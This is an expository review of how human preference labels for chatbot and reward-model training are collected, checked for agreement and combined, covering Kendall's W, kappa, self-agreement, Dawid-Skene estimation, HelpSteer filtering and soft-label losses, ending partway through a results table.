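*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on both ratings and pairwise comparisons, using 150 Chinese paintings and 15 specialists, five for each of three genres. The specialists first rated every painting from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, such as composition and brush technique. After two days' rest, they compared 612 pairs in their genre on the same dimensions, with ties allowed. Zhao and colleagues turned each person's judgements into a ranking and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

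Much of that gap could come from the extra work that went into the comparisons. On each dimension, a specialist rated a painting once but compared it with about 24 others. The comparisons took 108 hours in total, and the ratings took 7. A ranking based on 24 judgements per painting will contain less random error than one based on a single judgement, whatever the format.

For a fairer test based on individual judgements, the team converted the ratings into wins and ties on the same 612 pairs and calculated Fleiss' kappa for both formats. The specialists still agreed more in comparisons (0.373) than in ratings (0.306). One reason is that they used the rating scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparisons cancel out differences in strictness. However, the ratings always came first, so the specialists already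 knew the paintings when they compared them.

Ratings look better than comparisons per hour of work. A ranking from one specialist's comparisons took about seven hours of work and had a correlation of 0.860 with the full panel's comparison ranking. A ranking from three specialists' ratings took about an hour and a half of work and had a correlation of 0.910 with the full panel's rating order.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found no clear advantage in comparing chatbot responses over rating them individually. They took 720 items from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, each with two responses. Thirty-three graduate students rated the responses individually from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared them in pairs. Two students labelled each item.

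| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa, including strength | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Same verdict (A, B or tie) | 54% | 59% |
| Opposite winners | 14% | 19% |
| Weighted kappa, verdict only | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Comparisons produced more identical verdicts than ratings did, but also more contradictory ones. With ratings, one student's scores more often implied a tie while the other's implied a winner (32% of items, against 22% for comparisons). Which format shows higher agreement therefore depends on how the statistic treats ties. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so a detailed rubric might have given a different result.

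When only the verdict is considered, comparing items raised kappa by 0.07 for the paintings and 0.02 for the chatbot responses. These gains are too small to justify assuming that comparisons give cleaner data. Dsouza and Kovatchev also removed the items with the widest disagreements, 10–13% of the total, and took the resulting kappas of 0.70 and 0.72 as a sign of high quality, but random ratings from 1 to 5 would reach a kappa of 0.50 after the same cut.

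The same student gave the same verdict in both formats only 60% of the time, hardly more often than two students agreed within one format.

### Agreeing with oneself

Some disagreement between annotators arises because people don't always give the same label twice. In the three-day repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same response again in 68% of comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called that response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", but these groups had only 46 and 29 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance.

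How often annotators agree with themselves affects how their agreement with each other should be interpreted. Suppose everyone has a fixed favourite in each pair but names the other response by mistake one time in five. A person who labels the same pair twice will then give the same label 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Two people with the same favourites will also agree 68% of the time. Without measuring self-agreement, a researcher could easily mistake these errors for a difference in taste.

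*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analyses PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which people scored chatbot responses out of 100. It reports that the median annotator gave conflicting scores, at least 15 points apart, on 56.4% of pairs of similar prompts. Two prompts counted as similar if their embeddings from a small language model had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9.

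Differences between the responses can explain the result, because the definition requires similar prompts but ignores what the chatbot answered. Differences between the prompts can't, since the rate of conflict was still 54.8% when the similarity was 1.00. When Ghafouri and colleagues examined 136 conflicting pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical responses. In the other 71, a person had given different scores to different texts, which is what raters should do. PRISM's participants often scored several models' answers to the same opening prompt, so such cases probably account for much of the 56.4%.

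The paper's counts don't match either. Its main table lists 683 similar pairs in PRISM, 20% of them in conflict, but a robustness check with the same threshold lists 43,933 pairs, 55% of them in conflict. The median of 56.4% fits the second set much better.

In the remaining 44 cases, one person's scores for the same response to the same prompt, from the same model, differed by 15 to 90 points. One annotator, for example, scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. These are real inconsistencies unless something earlier in the conversation changed how the reply came across. But the researchers selected these cases because the scores conflicted, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often people contradict themselves on identical text.

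The paper's other dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better estimate. A hundred people rated the harmfulness of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100, and three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. A person's two ratings of a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. The 36% rate in the main table is less useful because it includes four pairs whose prompts ask for different things, such as a prompt about how a school records grades and another about pupils' personal details. Even the three reworded pairs are arguably not equivalent. Two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems received average ratings of 80 and 65, so the group as a whole found one wording more harmful.

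Ghafouri and colleagues also found that removing the more inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. They measured inconsistency here by how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on one theme, relative to random sets of that person's ratings. An annotator who carefully distinguished mild prompts from serious ones would look inconsistent by this measure, so the filter may have removed careful annotators along with unreliable ones.

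### Agreement on the wrong thing

Labels can be reliable (consistent) without being valid (measuring the intended quality). If two annotators always pick the longer response, and the longer one is A about half the time, their kappa is 1 even if they read neither response. HelpSteer3's tie-break in favour of the shorter response can similarly raise agreement without making the labels more valid. James adds that tight deadlines can raise agreement by pushing annotators towards superficial judgements.

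Length is hard to rule out as the reason annotators prefer an answer, because longer answers are often better. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had people judge answers to legal tasks that the researchers had written at known levels of quality. People identified the better answer more successfully by comparing answers than by scoring them with a rubric, and comparisons took a median of 1.9 minutes instead of 4.7. But the better answers were also longer, and the researchers estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage above chance was associated with length. They don't call all of this bias, since a good legal answer may need the extra space for exceptions and detail. The data don't show whether annotators noticed the detail or only the length.

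Individual cases can show more clearly whether annotators relied on length. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), two people compared mathematical proofs by language models on several dimensions. They sometimes agreed on the opposite verdict from the one word counts would predict, and they often preferred one proof on some dimensions and the other on the rest. This is good evidence that they read the proofs. But these examples come from comparisons with clear results, so they don't show how often annotators relied on length elsewhere.

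Agreement between LLM judges needs the same caution. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 gave identical verdicts 82% of the time, while the two human annotators did so 44% of the time. The models may have applied the criteria more consistently, or they may have taken the same shortcuts, and the agreement rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

A validity test needs items where the shortcut favors the wrong response. For the sky prompt, a project could pair a short, correct explanation with a longer, more polished one that says the sky reflects the sea. Annotators who follow the rubric will pick the short one. If several annotators pick the long one, their agreement is evidence of a problem.

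### What a pilot should measure

These tests are most useful before the guideline is final, because a vague rule then affects a few hundred labels instead of tens of thousands. A pilot for preference labels should measure at least:

- agreement on the winner, on ties and on strength, separately for each dimension and before any filtering
- how often two annotators name opposite winners
- how often people repeat their own choice when the same pair returns days later with the responses in swapped positions
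- how often annotators choose correctly when the worse response is longer or better formatted
- each annotator's share of ties and of "much better" labels
- the share of items that each planned filter would remove.

Separate judgements can also show which dimensions matter to people's overall view. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people rate how similar two responses were overall and then, in a second round, how similar they were in meaning and in form. Meaning mattered more, but form was still associated with the overall ratings when meaning was held constant. A pilot could use the same approach to check whether each rubric dimension is related to the overall preference.

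To test self-agreement, the painting study repeated 30 pairs per specialist, with at least ten other pairs in between. The specialists matched their earlier answers 78% to 93% of the time. A gap of several days is a harder test because people have more time to forget what they chose.

Pilots are often too small to compare two guidelines. With 100 pairs, two options chosen equally often and 73% raw agreement, kappa is 0.46, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.29 to 0.63. If two versions were tested on separate samples of that size, their kappas would have to differ by about 0.25 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With 400 pairs, the interval narrows to between 0.37 and 0.55.

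The most informative comparison is between how often annotators agree with their own earlier labels and how often they agree with each other. If annotators reliably repeat their own labels but differ from one another, they are probably applying different standards, and the guideline needs a clearer rule or priority. If they can't repeat their own labels, the responses may be too close to separate or the question too vague, and another rule about priorities is unlikely to help. People who helped revise a rule will remember the discussion, so the revised guideline needs testing on new pairs with new annotators.

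## Reducing several annotators' labels to one

Even with a well-tested guideline, annotators will disagree about some pairs, and most training methods accept only one label per pair. The usual ways of combining labels assume that every pair has one right answer and that anyone who chooses differently has made an error. Choosing one common rule over another can reverse the winner for the same set of labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) observes that technical reports often give only partial reasons, or none, for such design choices.

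### Four simple rules

A majority vote counts winners and ignores strength of preference. The mean includes strength, so a few strong labels can outweigh a larger number of weak ones. The median is the middle label once the labels are in order, which limits the influence of extreme labels. Full consensus keeps a pair only if every annotator picked the same winner. In this table, negative labels favour response A, and the last column applies the HelpSteer rule of averaging the three closest labels:

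| Labels | Majority | Mean | Median | Full consensus | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, −1, +1, +2 | A | −0.2 | −1 | Dropped | −1 |
| −3, −3, +1, +1, +1 | B | −0.6 | +1 | Dropped | +1 |
| −1, −1, +1 | A | −0.33 | −1 | Dropped | 0 |
| −3, −1, +2, +3 | None | +0.25 | +0.5 | Dropped | Dropped |

In the second row, three annotators slightly prefer B and two find A much better. The mean favours A, and every other rule that produces a winner favours B. The mean is the better choice if the two annotators who preferred A noticed a serious error in B, but the majority is better if they just use "much better" more freely than the others.

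Requiring full consensus gives more accurate labels than a majority vote, but it is expensive because many annotated pairs end up without a label. Suppose each annotator independently picks the better response 80% of the time. A majority vote of three annotators is then right 90% of the time, and a majority vote of five is right 94% of the time. When three annotators all agree, they are right 98% of the time, but they all agree on only 52% of pairs.

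These figures also assume that every pair is equally hard. Dorner and Hardt (2024) point out in *Don't Label Twice* that voting helps less when accuracy varies between items. In the extreme case, annotators are all right about some pairs and all wrong about the rest, so extra votes change nothing.

### What the HelpSteer filter removes

Wang and colleagues drop an item if its three closest labels span more than two points. For the labels −3, −1, +2 and +3, the closest three are −1, +2 and +3, which span four points, so the item is dropped. A fifth label could have kept the item and made either response the winner. With an extra +1, the closest three would be +1, +2 and +3, and B would win with a final label of +2. With an extra −2, A would win with a final label of −2.

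In 2024, this test removed about 10% of roughly 10,100 items. 22% of the remaining items averaged zero, and excluding them left 7,118 usable pairs.

Within the two-point limit, the average of three labels can round to zero only if they are slight preferences that split two to one, such as −1, −1 and +1. A majority vote would therefore have produced a winner for nearly all of the zeros. In about a third of them, the annotators' separate helpfulness scores also differed between the two responses, which suggests some of these pairs had a real winner.

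If annotators are independent and equally accurate, a two-to-one majority is right only as often as a single annotator, because one of the two majority votes cancels the dissenting vote. Dropping such pairs makes sense if their labels are close to random. But a project that collects one label per pair accepts labels no more reliable than these for its whole dataset.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues attributed wide disagreement either to the task being too subjective or to some annotators missing something important. The filter removes both kinds of pair. Careful readers could easily give two poems in different styles scores of −3, −1, +2 and +3. Two answers to a factual question could just as easily receive those scores if only some annotators noticed an invented source. The remaining pairs therefore probably include fewer requests for humour, fiction or advice on matters of taste.

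Removing outliers can also delete the only correct label. Suppose three annotators like a fluent answer and record +1, +2 and +2, while a fourth looks up its main claim, finds it false and records −3. The three closest labels average 1.67, which rounds to +2, and the item looks uncontroversial. A project could guard against this by having someone read the explanation for any strong label the filter would discard.

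The experimental evidence favours the filter. In the 2024 tests, Wang and colleagues' best unextrapolated reward model scored 93.7 on RewardBench. Adding back the items with wide disagreement lowered the score to 92.7, and averaging all the labels instead of the closest three lowered it to 92.3. However, the team chose each run's best checkpoint by its RewardBench score, so gaps this small are uncertain. Every RewardBench item also has a designated winner, so the benchmark can't show what a reward model loses when its training data contain few contested pairs.

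### Estimating each annotator's error rates

All the rules so far treat annotators as equally reliable. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the annotators' error rates and the right answers together. It gives each annotator a table of probabilities, such as how often that person answers B when the right answer is A. The calculation alternates between two steps:

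1. Take the current best guess at the right answers and count how often each annotator departs from it.
2. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each right answer.

For a pair with labels *y*<sub>j</sub> from several annotators, the second step is:

$$P(t \mid \text{labels}) \;\propto\; \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$$

Here π<sub>t</sub> is the share of all pairs whose right answer is *t*, and *C* is the probability that annotator *j* gives the label *y*<sub>j</sub> when the right answer is *t*.

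Suppose three people label 20 pairs, and the first guess is the majority vote:

| Number of pairs | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | A | A | A |
| 4 | A | A | B | A |
| 4 | A | B | A | A |
| 1 | A | B | B | B |
| 9 | B | B | B | B |

The majority label is A for ten pairs and B for the other ten. On the A pairs, annotator 1 always answered A, while annotators 2 and 3 each answered B four times, an error rate of 40%. On the B pairs, annotators 2 and 3 always answered B, while annotator 1 answered A once, an error rate of 10%.

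The single pair labelled A, B, B has a weight of 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08 for A and 0.5 × 0.1 × 1.0 × 1.0 = 0.05 for B, so the probability of A is 0.08/0.13, or 62%. A comes out ahead despite the two-to-one vote for B because annotators 2 and 3 often say B by mistake, while annotator 1 rarely says A by mistake. The other 19 answers stay the same. The next round counts the contested pair as 62% A and 38% B, recalculates the error rates and raises the probability of A to 84%. Further rounds push it towards 100%, which is far more confidence than 20 pairs can justify.

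### When the estimates go wrong

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that, for a given right answer, annotators make their mistakes independently. A shared bias violates this assumption. Suppose annotators 2 and 3 always choose the longer response, annotator 1 is always right, and the longer response is worse in 8 of 20 pairs. The longer response wins every majority vote, so the method rates annotators 2 and 3 as perfect and annotator 1 as 60% accurate. More rounds don't change this. Only outside information, such as pairs with verified answers, can reveal the error.

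Ito and Kashima classify the method as accounting for differences between annotators but not for cognitive biases such as the halo effect. It also doesn't account for how difficult each item is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, which includes difficulty by setting the chance of a correct label to 1/(1+*e*<sup>−αβ</sup>), where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. An annotator with α = 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, but only 62% when β is 0.25. GLAD can therefore attribute a split vote to a hard pair as well as to poor annotators.

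Responses also differ in quality by degrees, while Dawid and Skene's method sorts items into classes. *AGORA* (2026), which studies how to combine ratings from LLM judges, proves that this mismatch keeps the method's error above a minimum level when quality is continuous. The method may then never become more accurate than a plain average, however many items there are.

Sparse data are a more ordinary obstacle. With six possible labels, as in HelpSteer, each annotator needs a table with 30 free probabilities. HelpSteer3 has more than 6,400 annotators, and its published items include only about 20 to 30 labels from each on average, so those tables would be mostly guesswork. Reducing the labels to A, B and tie lowers the number from 30 to six.

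When the assumptions do hold, the gains can be large. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated three, five or seven votes per item. Dawid and Skene's method recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote, and three to 3.5 points more often when there were no adversarial annotators. A simpler scheme that gave each annotator one reliability weight barely beat the majority vote, because expert and mediocre annotators alike tended to get the maximum weight. In these simulations the annotators erred independently, as the method requires, and every product had a correct category, but comparisons of chatbot responses may not meet either condition.

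### A test on preference labels

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied the method to chatbot training in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. Their main dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 pairs and 227 annotators. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two annotators with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each pair. Annotators therefore averaged about 184 labels each, enough for a three-way error table in most cases.

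Huang and colleagues reduced the helpfulness labels to A, B or tie, estimated the right answers with Dawid and Skene's method and dropped the estimated ties. They then gave each remaining pair a training weight. To calculate it, they take the share *P* of reliability-weighted votes for each side, ignoring ties, and measure how evenly the vote splits with the entropy *H*, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. The weight is:

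$$w=\tfrac12\left[\tanh\!\left(\frac{1-H}{\lambda}\right)+1\right]$$

With λ at 1 and equally reliable annotators, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a three-to-one split gets 0.59 and an even split gets the minimum, 0.50. The formula therefore discounts contested pairs only mildly.

The following results are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, trained with DPO on MultiPref. Both benchmarks use an LLM judge to compute a win rate, and the AlpacaEval figures adjust for response length:

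| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Equal votes, least confident pairs removed | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Training weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability estimates only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Reliability estimates and training weights | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain comes from the reliability estimates. The full procedure improved 32 of 36 results, 15 of them by a statistically significant margin, across two datasets, two base models, three training methods and three measures. The largest gains came with SimPO, a variant of DPO that trained poorly on the second dataset. On that dataset, the procedure raised Llama's unadjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 12.3% to 25.6%, still below the untrained model's 31.6%.

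The improvement may come more from dropping pairs than from finding better winners. The share of ties rose from 12% under equal votes to 29% with the reliability estimates, which left 7,424 training pairs instead of 9,177. Removing the least confident pairs recovered some of the benefit without reliability estimates. A fairer comparison would drop the same number of pairs under equal voting, starting with the most evenly split.

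The reliability score is also hard to interpret. It averages an annotator's accuracy on A, B and ties, so someone who always names the right winner but never records a tie can score at most 0.67. The average score on MultiPref was 0.65. Some low scores may therefore belong to annotators who avoid ties rather than to careless ones. The lowest scores mostly belonged to annotators who gave very few labels.

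The second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in an item's list in place of an annotator ID. This treats everyone listed first as one person. The procedure still improved most results, but it can't have done so by estimating how reliable each annotator was. Differences between positions might partly reflect differences between items, since only items with extra annotators have labels in the later positions.

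### Preference strength in the loss

Once a pair has a final label, its strength can still affect training. Besides the scaled loss described earlier, which multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength *m*, Wang and colleagues tested a margin loss that the Llama 2 team introduced in 2023. It subtracts *m* from the score gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)-m\big)$$

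The two versions respond differently to mistakes. In this table, a negative gap means that the reward model prefers the rejected response:

| Score gap | Label | Ordinary | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Slightly better | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| +1 | Much better | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −3 | Slightly better | 3.05 | 4.02 | 3.05 |
| −3 | Much better | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin loss always falls as the gap widens in the right direction, so the loss of 2.13 in the second row can't push the model away from a correct prediction, as Wang and colleagues worry it could. The gradients in that row are also similar, at 0.88 for the margin loss and 0.81 for the scaled loss. In the last row they differ much more, at 1.00 for the margin loss and 2.86 for the scaled loss. Scaling therefore concentrates training on clear preferences that the model gets badly wrong.

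With models trained from scratch, the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5 on RewardBench, and the scaled loss scored 92.7. Scaling helped on hard chat and safety items but lowered the reasoning score from 97.9 to 96.0. When the team started from a model already trained on helpfulness ratings, the ordinary, margin and scaled losses scored 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7. The choice of loss made almost no difference in DPO, where the Arena-Hard scores were 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with a margin of error of nearly three points.

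Both versions change what the scores mean if a project trains on individual votes. Suppose the earlier split of seven votes for A and three for B consists entirely of slight preferences. The scaled loss still trains the model to give A a 70% chance of being preferred, but the margin loss trains it to give A 81%. If the three who prefer B call it much better, the scaled loss gives their votes a total weight of nine, against seven for A, and the model learns to favour B. The project may want that result, but it should choose it deliberately.

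### More labels per pair or more pairs

Three labels on one pair cost about as much as one label on each of three pairs. Dorner and Hardt prove that one label per item is best for deciding which of two systems is better, once the budget is large enough. Their theorem covers classifiers that choose between two answers, including reward models that pick a winner.

Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time and a team can afford 300 labels. It can label 300 pairs once, or label 100 pairs three times and take the majority, which is right about 90% of the time. When a test set compares two reward models that are close in quality, its value is roughly proportional to the number of pairs times (2*q* − 1)², where *q* is the accuracy of the final label. That gives 108 for single labels and 63 for triple labels, so the triple-label design would need about 520 labels to match the single-label design.

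*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports the same pattern with real ratings. Studies with one rating per document ranked systems more consistently than studies with two ratings each on half as many documents. Dorner and Hardt list exceptions, including cases where new items are expensive or annotators' errors systematically favour the worse system. The second could easily arise if annotators and the worse reward model both favour long answers.

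The best number of raters per item changes if a project wants to measure the spread of opinion. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated tests based on datasets about toxicity, chatbot safety and jobs. One or two raters per item were best for majority-vote accuracy in four of five datasets, but the best number ranged from 40 to 240 when the measure compared whole distributions of answers. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, summarize this work as showing that three to five raters are often too few, though the simulations suggest that this is usually too many for accuracy alone. Even the range of 40 to 240 may be too low for measuring the spread. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number rose, from 40 to 100 in one case, when simulations tracked each rater's habits across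 items.

For training data, the older studies that Dorner and Hardt review reach different conclusions. In 2008, Sheng and colleagues found that repeated labels were better for some decision trees when labels were very noisy. In 2021, Chen and colleagues found that more items were better for fine-tuning language models with realistic noise, which is closer to the case of reward models. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which predicts how panels of annotators will label emotions in conversations, also found that spreading labels evenly over items beat concentrating them, at all 15 budget levels. A second extra label on an item helped only about a third as much as the first, or slightly more.

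The HelpSteer filter seems to support the opposite conclusion, but its test did not hold the budget fixed. The team published 24,698 written justifications, so it collected at least that many labels to obtain 7,118 usable pairs. The test does not show whether single labels on 24,000 different pairs would have trained a better or worse reward model.

Liu and colleagues gained almost nothing from adding 12 million uncurated pairs to their seed set, while adding curated pairs brought steady improvement. This is evidence for checking labels, though not necessarily for collecting several human labels on each pair. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared good labels at a notional $1 each with weak ones at $0.10 on five classification tasks. Weak labels alone were best for budgets up to $64, good labels alone above $1,024, and a mixture in between.

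A project can collect two labels per pair and a third only if the first two annotators choose different winners. The result is always the same as a majority of three, but with annotators who are right 80% of the time it takes an average of 2.32 labels per pair, so the same number of labels covers 29% more pairs. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) used a more elaborate version that stops once the estimated confidence in a label is high enough, and reports labelling about 23% to 50% more images on the same budget. A team training a reward model could label most pairs once and collect repeated labels only for a random sample, to measure agreement, and for pairs where the first annotator reports doubt.

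## Keeping disagreement in the data

Methods that estimate annotators' error rates treat a dissenting label as a mistake, but annotators may disagree because one prefers a short answer and another a thorough one, or because they read an ambiguous prompt differently. A project that stores only the winning response loses the information about these differences.

### Why annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators chose opposite winners and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. That was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The team read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

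| Cause | What annotators disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous task | Which reading of the prompt is right | 20% | 22% |
| Length | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or plain paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of writing is more appealing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
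| Safety | Whether a request is acceptable | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Answer against refusal | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal against refusal | How to decline | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether a fault exists and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains why most of the disputes about safety and refusals are there.

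Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and not from annotation errors. The shares only partly support this, because the researchers inferred the causes by reading the pairs. When three of them sorted the same 100 pairs, they agreed only moderately (kappa just under 0.6). Responses can also differ in length when annotators agree on the winner, so a difference in length doesn't prove that length caused the disagreement.

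Ordinary mistakes would also make annotators disagree on many pairs. If four annotators have identical tastes but each independently picks the wrong response 10% of the time, they will split on 34% of pairs.

### What a better guideline can remove

A guideline's author can ask whether annotators who disagree would change their labels if they knew all the facts. They usually would if the disagreement comes from an error. For example, if one annotator misses an invented source, the project can provide more time, a search engine or a specialist, and it has no reason to keep the mistaken label.

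Ambiguous tasks are also fairly easy to address. One HelpSteer2 prompt is "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response describes itself as a reliable database, and the other acts as the server by showing a command prompt. A guideline can specify which reading annotators should assume, or whether to reward a response that asks the user to clarify.

Rules about length, format and complexity can make annotators agree on answers that users would disagree about. HelpSteer3's average-adult standard settles many disputes about technical detail, but a physicist who asks about the sky may still find the preferred answer too simple. Similarly, when the developer decides what the chatbot should decline, agreement between annotators shows that they understood the policy, even if many users dislike it.

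Disagreements about taste are the hardest to settle with guidelines. One prompt in MultiPref asks for a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. A guideline can require a usable recipe and plenty of invented words, but if both responses have them, any further rule would only replace the annotators' taste with the guideline author's.

### Training on the split

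A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each response. If a share *q* prefers A, and *d* is A's score minus B's, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}=-q\log\sigma(d)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-d)$$

For a 3–2 split in favour of A, *q* is 0.6:

| Score gap *d* | Soft label (60% for A) | Single label ("A wins") |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.05 |

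The soft loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the share of votes, as with the earlier split of seven votes to three. Here that happens at a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Entering the five labels separately has the same effect, except that items with more labels then carry more weight.

A share estimated from five annotators is imprecise. If 80% of all users prefer A, five random annotators will split 3–2 for A about 20% of the time, and a majority will favour B about 6% of the time. These errors tend to cancel out over many similar pairs, because the loss depends linearly on *q*.

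Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, keep a single winner but scale the margin loss described earlier by agreement. If *k* of *n* votes favour A, the margin is:

$$m=\frac{|k-n/2|}{n/2}$$

A 3–2 split gives a margin of 0.2, a 4–1 split gives 0.6 and a unanimous vote gives 1. At a score gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 without a margin, 0.37 for a 3–2 pair and 0.69 for a unanimous one. The method therefore pushes scores apart most strongly on pairs where people agree. It sets no limit on the gap for contested pairs, because the loss for a 3–2 pair keeps falling as the gap grows.

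Padmakumar and colleagues had only one human label per pair, so they sampled ten votes from Llama 3 70B to set each margin. The formula does not account for which side the votes favour, so if all ten contradict the human label, the margin is still 1 and training pushes hardest towards the human's choice.

They tested the result on 150 pairs for which three people had estimated how many users out of ten would prefer each response. The correlation between the model's predictions and those estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several good answers and stayed at 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer. Only about 100 pairs came from prompts with several good answers, so chance could explain a gain of that size.

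### Predicting how far people differ

A 50% soft label can mean that everyone finds two responses equal, or that half the annotators love A and the other half love B. A single score per response can't represent the difference. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models to predict an average score and a spread for each response. They treat a gap of less than 0.5 as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. If the average gap is zero, the spread determines the labels:

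| Standard deviation of the gap | B significantly better | B slightly better | Tie | A slightly better | A significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 23% | 17% | 20% | 17% | 23% |

Another version, for datasets with individual ratings, predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5. It flags a response as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely.

The team tested whether models could recognize strongly contested pairs, using AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random contested pair as more divisive than a random agreed one. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance. Models that predicted a spread scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and the version that predicts each score reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Predicting a spread did not make the models less accurate at picking winners. However,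 even 0.65 is too low to decide reliably which pairs need more labels.

Ordinary models do respond a little to disagreement. One model trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they diverged and 0.86 when most saw a tie. Zhang and colleagues describe the gaps on diverging pairs as similar to those on agreed pairs, but this model's gap on diverging pairs is about halfway between its gaps on agreed pairs and ties.

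In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied contested items with far more labels. They found that language models give similar answers to open-ended requests. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly answered that time is a river or, less often, a weaver. They also collected 25 human labels on each of 500 pairs of responses to such prompts and compared these labels with scores from reward models and LLM judges.

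The scores correlated less with human preferences on contested pairs. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.24 on all pairs and 0.03 on the 65% with the most disagreement. For a reward model from the Tulu 3 series, it fell from 0.40 to 0.17. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models do worse on these pairs because they learn mostly from examples people agree on.

Part of the drop would occur with any judge, because selecting near-even splits leaves little variation in the human scores. Halving that variation is enough to lower a correlation from 0.24 to 0.12. Even with 25 labels, the observed share can easily be ten percentage points from the true one, which matters most when the true share is close to half. The disagreement measure also reaches its maximum both for an even split and for a pair that everyone calls a tie, so some of the "contested" pairs may not divide people.

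### Five ways to handle the same ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether keeping disagreement improves training. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot responses from 1 to 5 on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The 1,761 responses were an uncensored chatbot's answers to prompts related to gender. On average, 3.1 people rated each response.

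Raters differed on 85% of items. The figure is high partly because a 4 against a 5 counted as disagreement. Three people rating at random would differ on 96%.

The team built five training sets from the toxicity ratings and used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1. In a check on 50 responses, its scores agreed with those of two human experts 85% of the time. These are the average changes from the untrained models:

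| Labels used for training | Change in toxicity | Labels available |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average rating, rounded | −0.229 | 1,761 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 | 1,761 |
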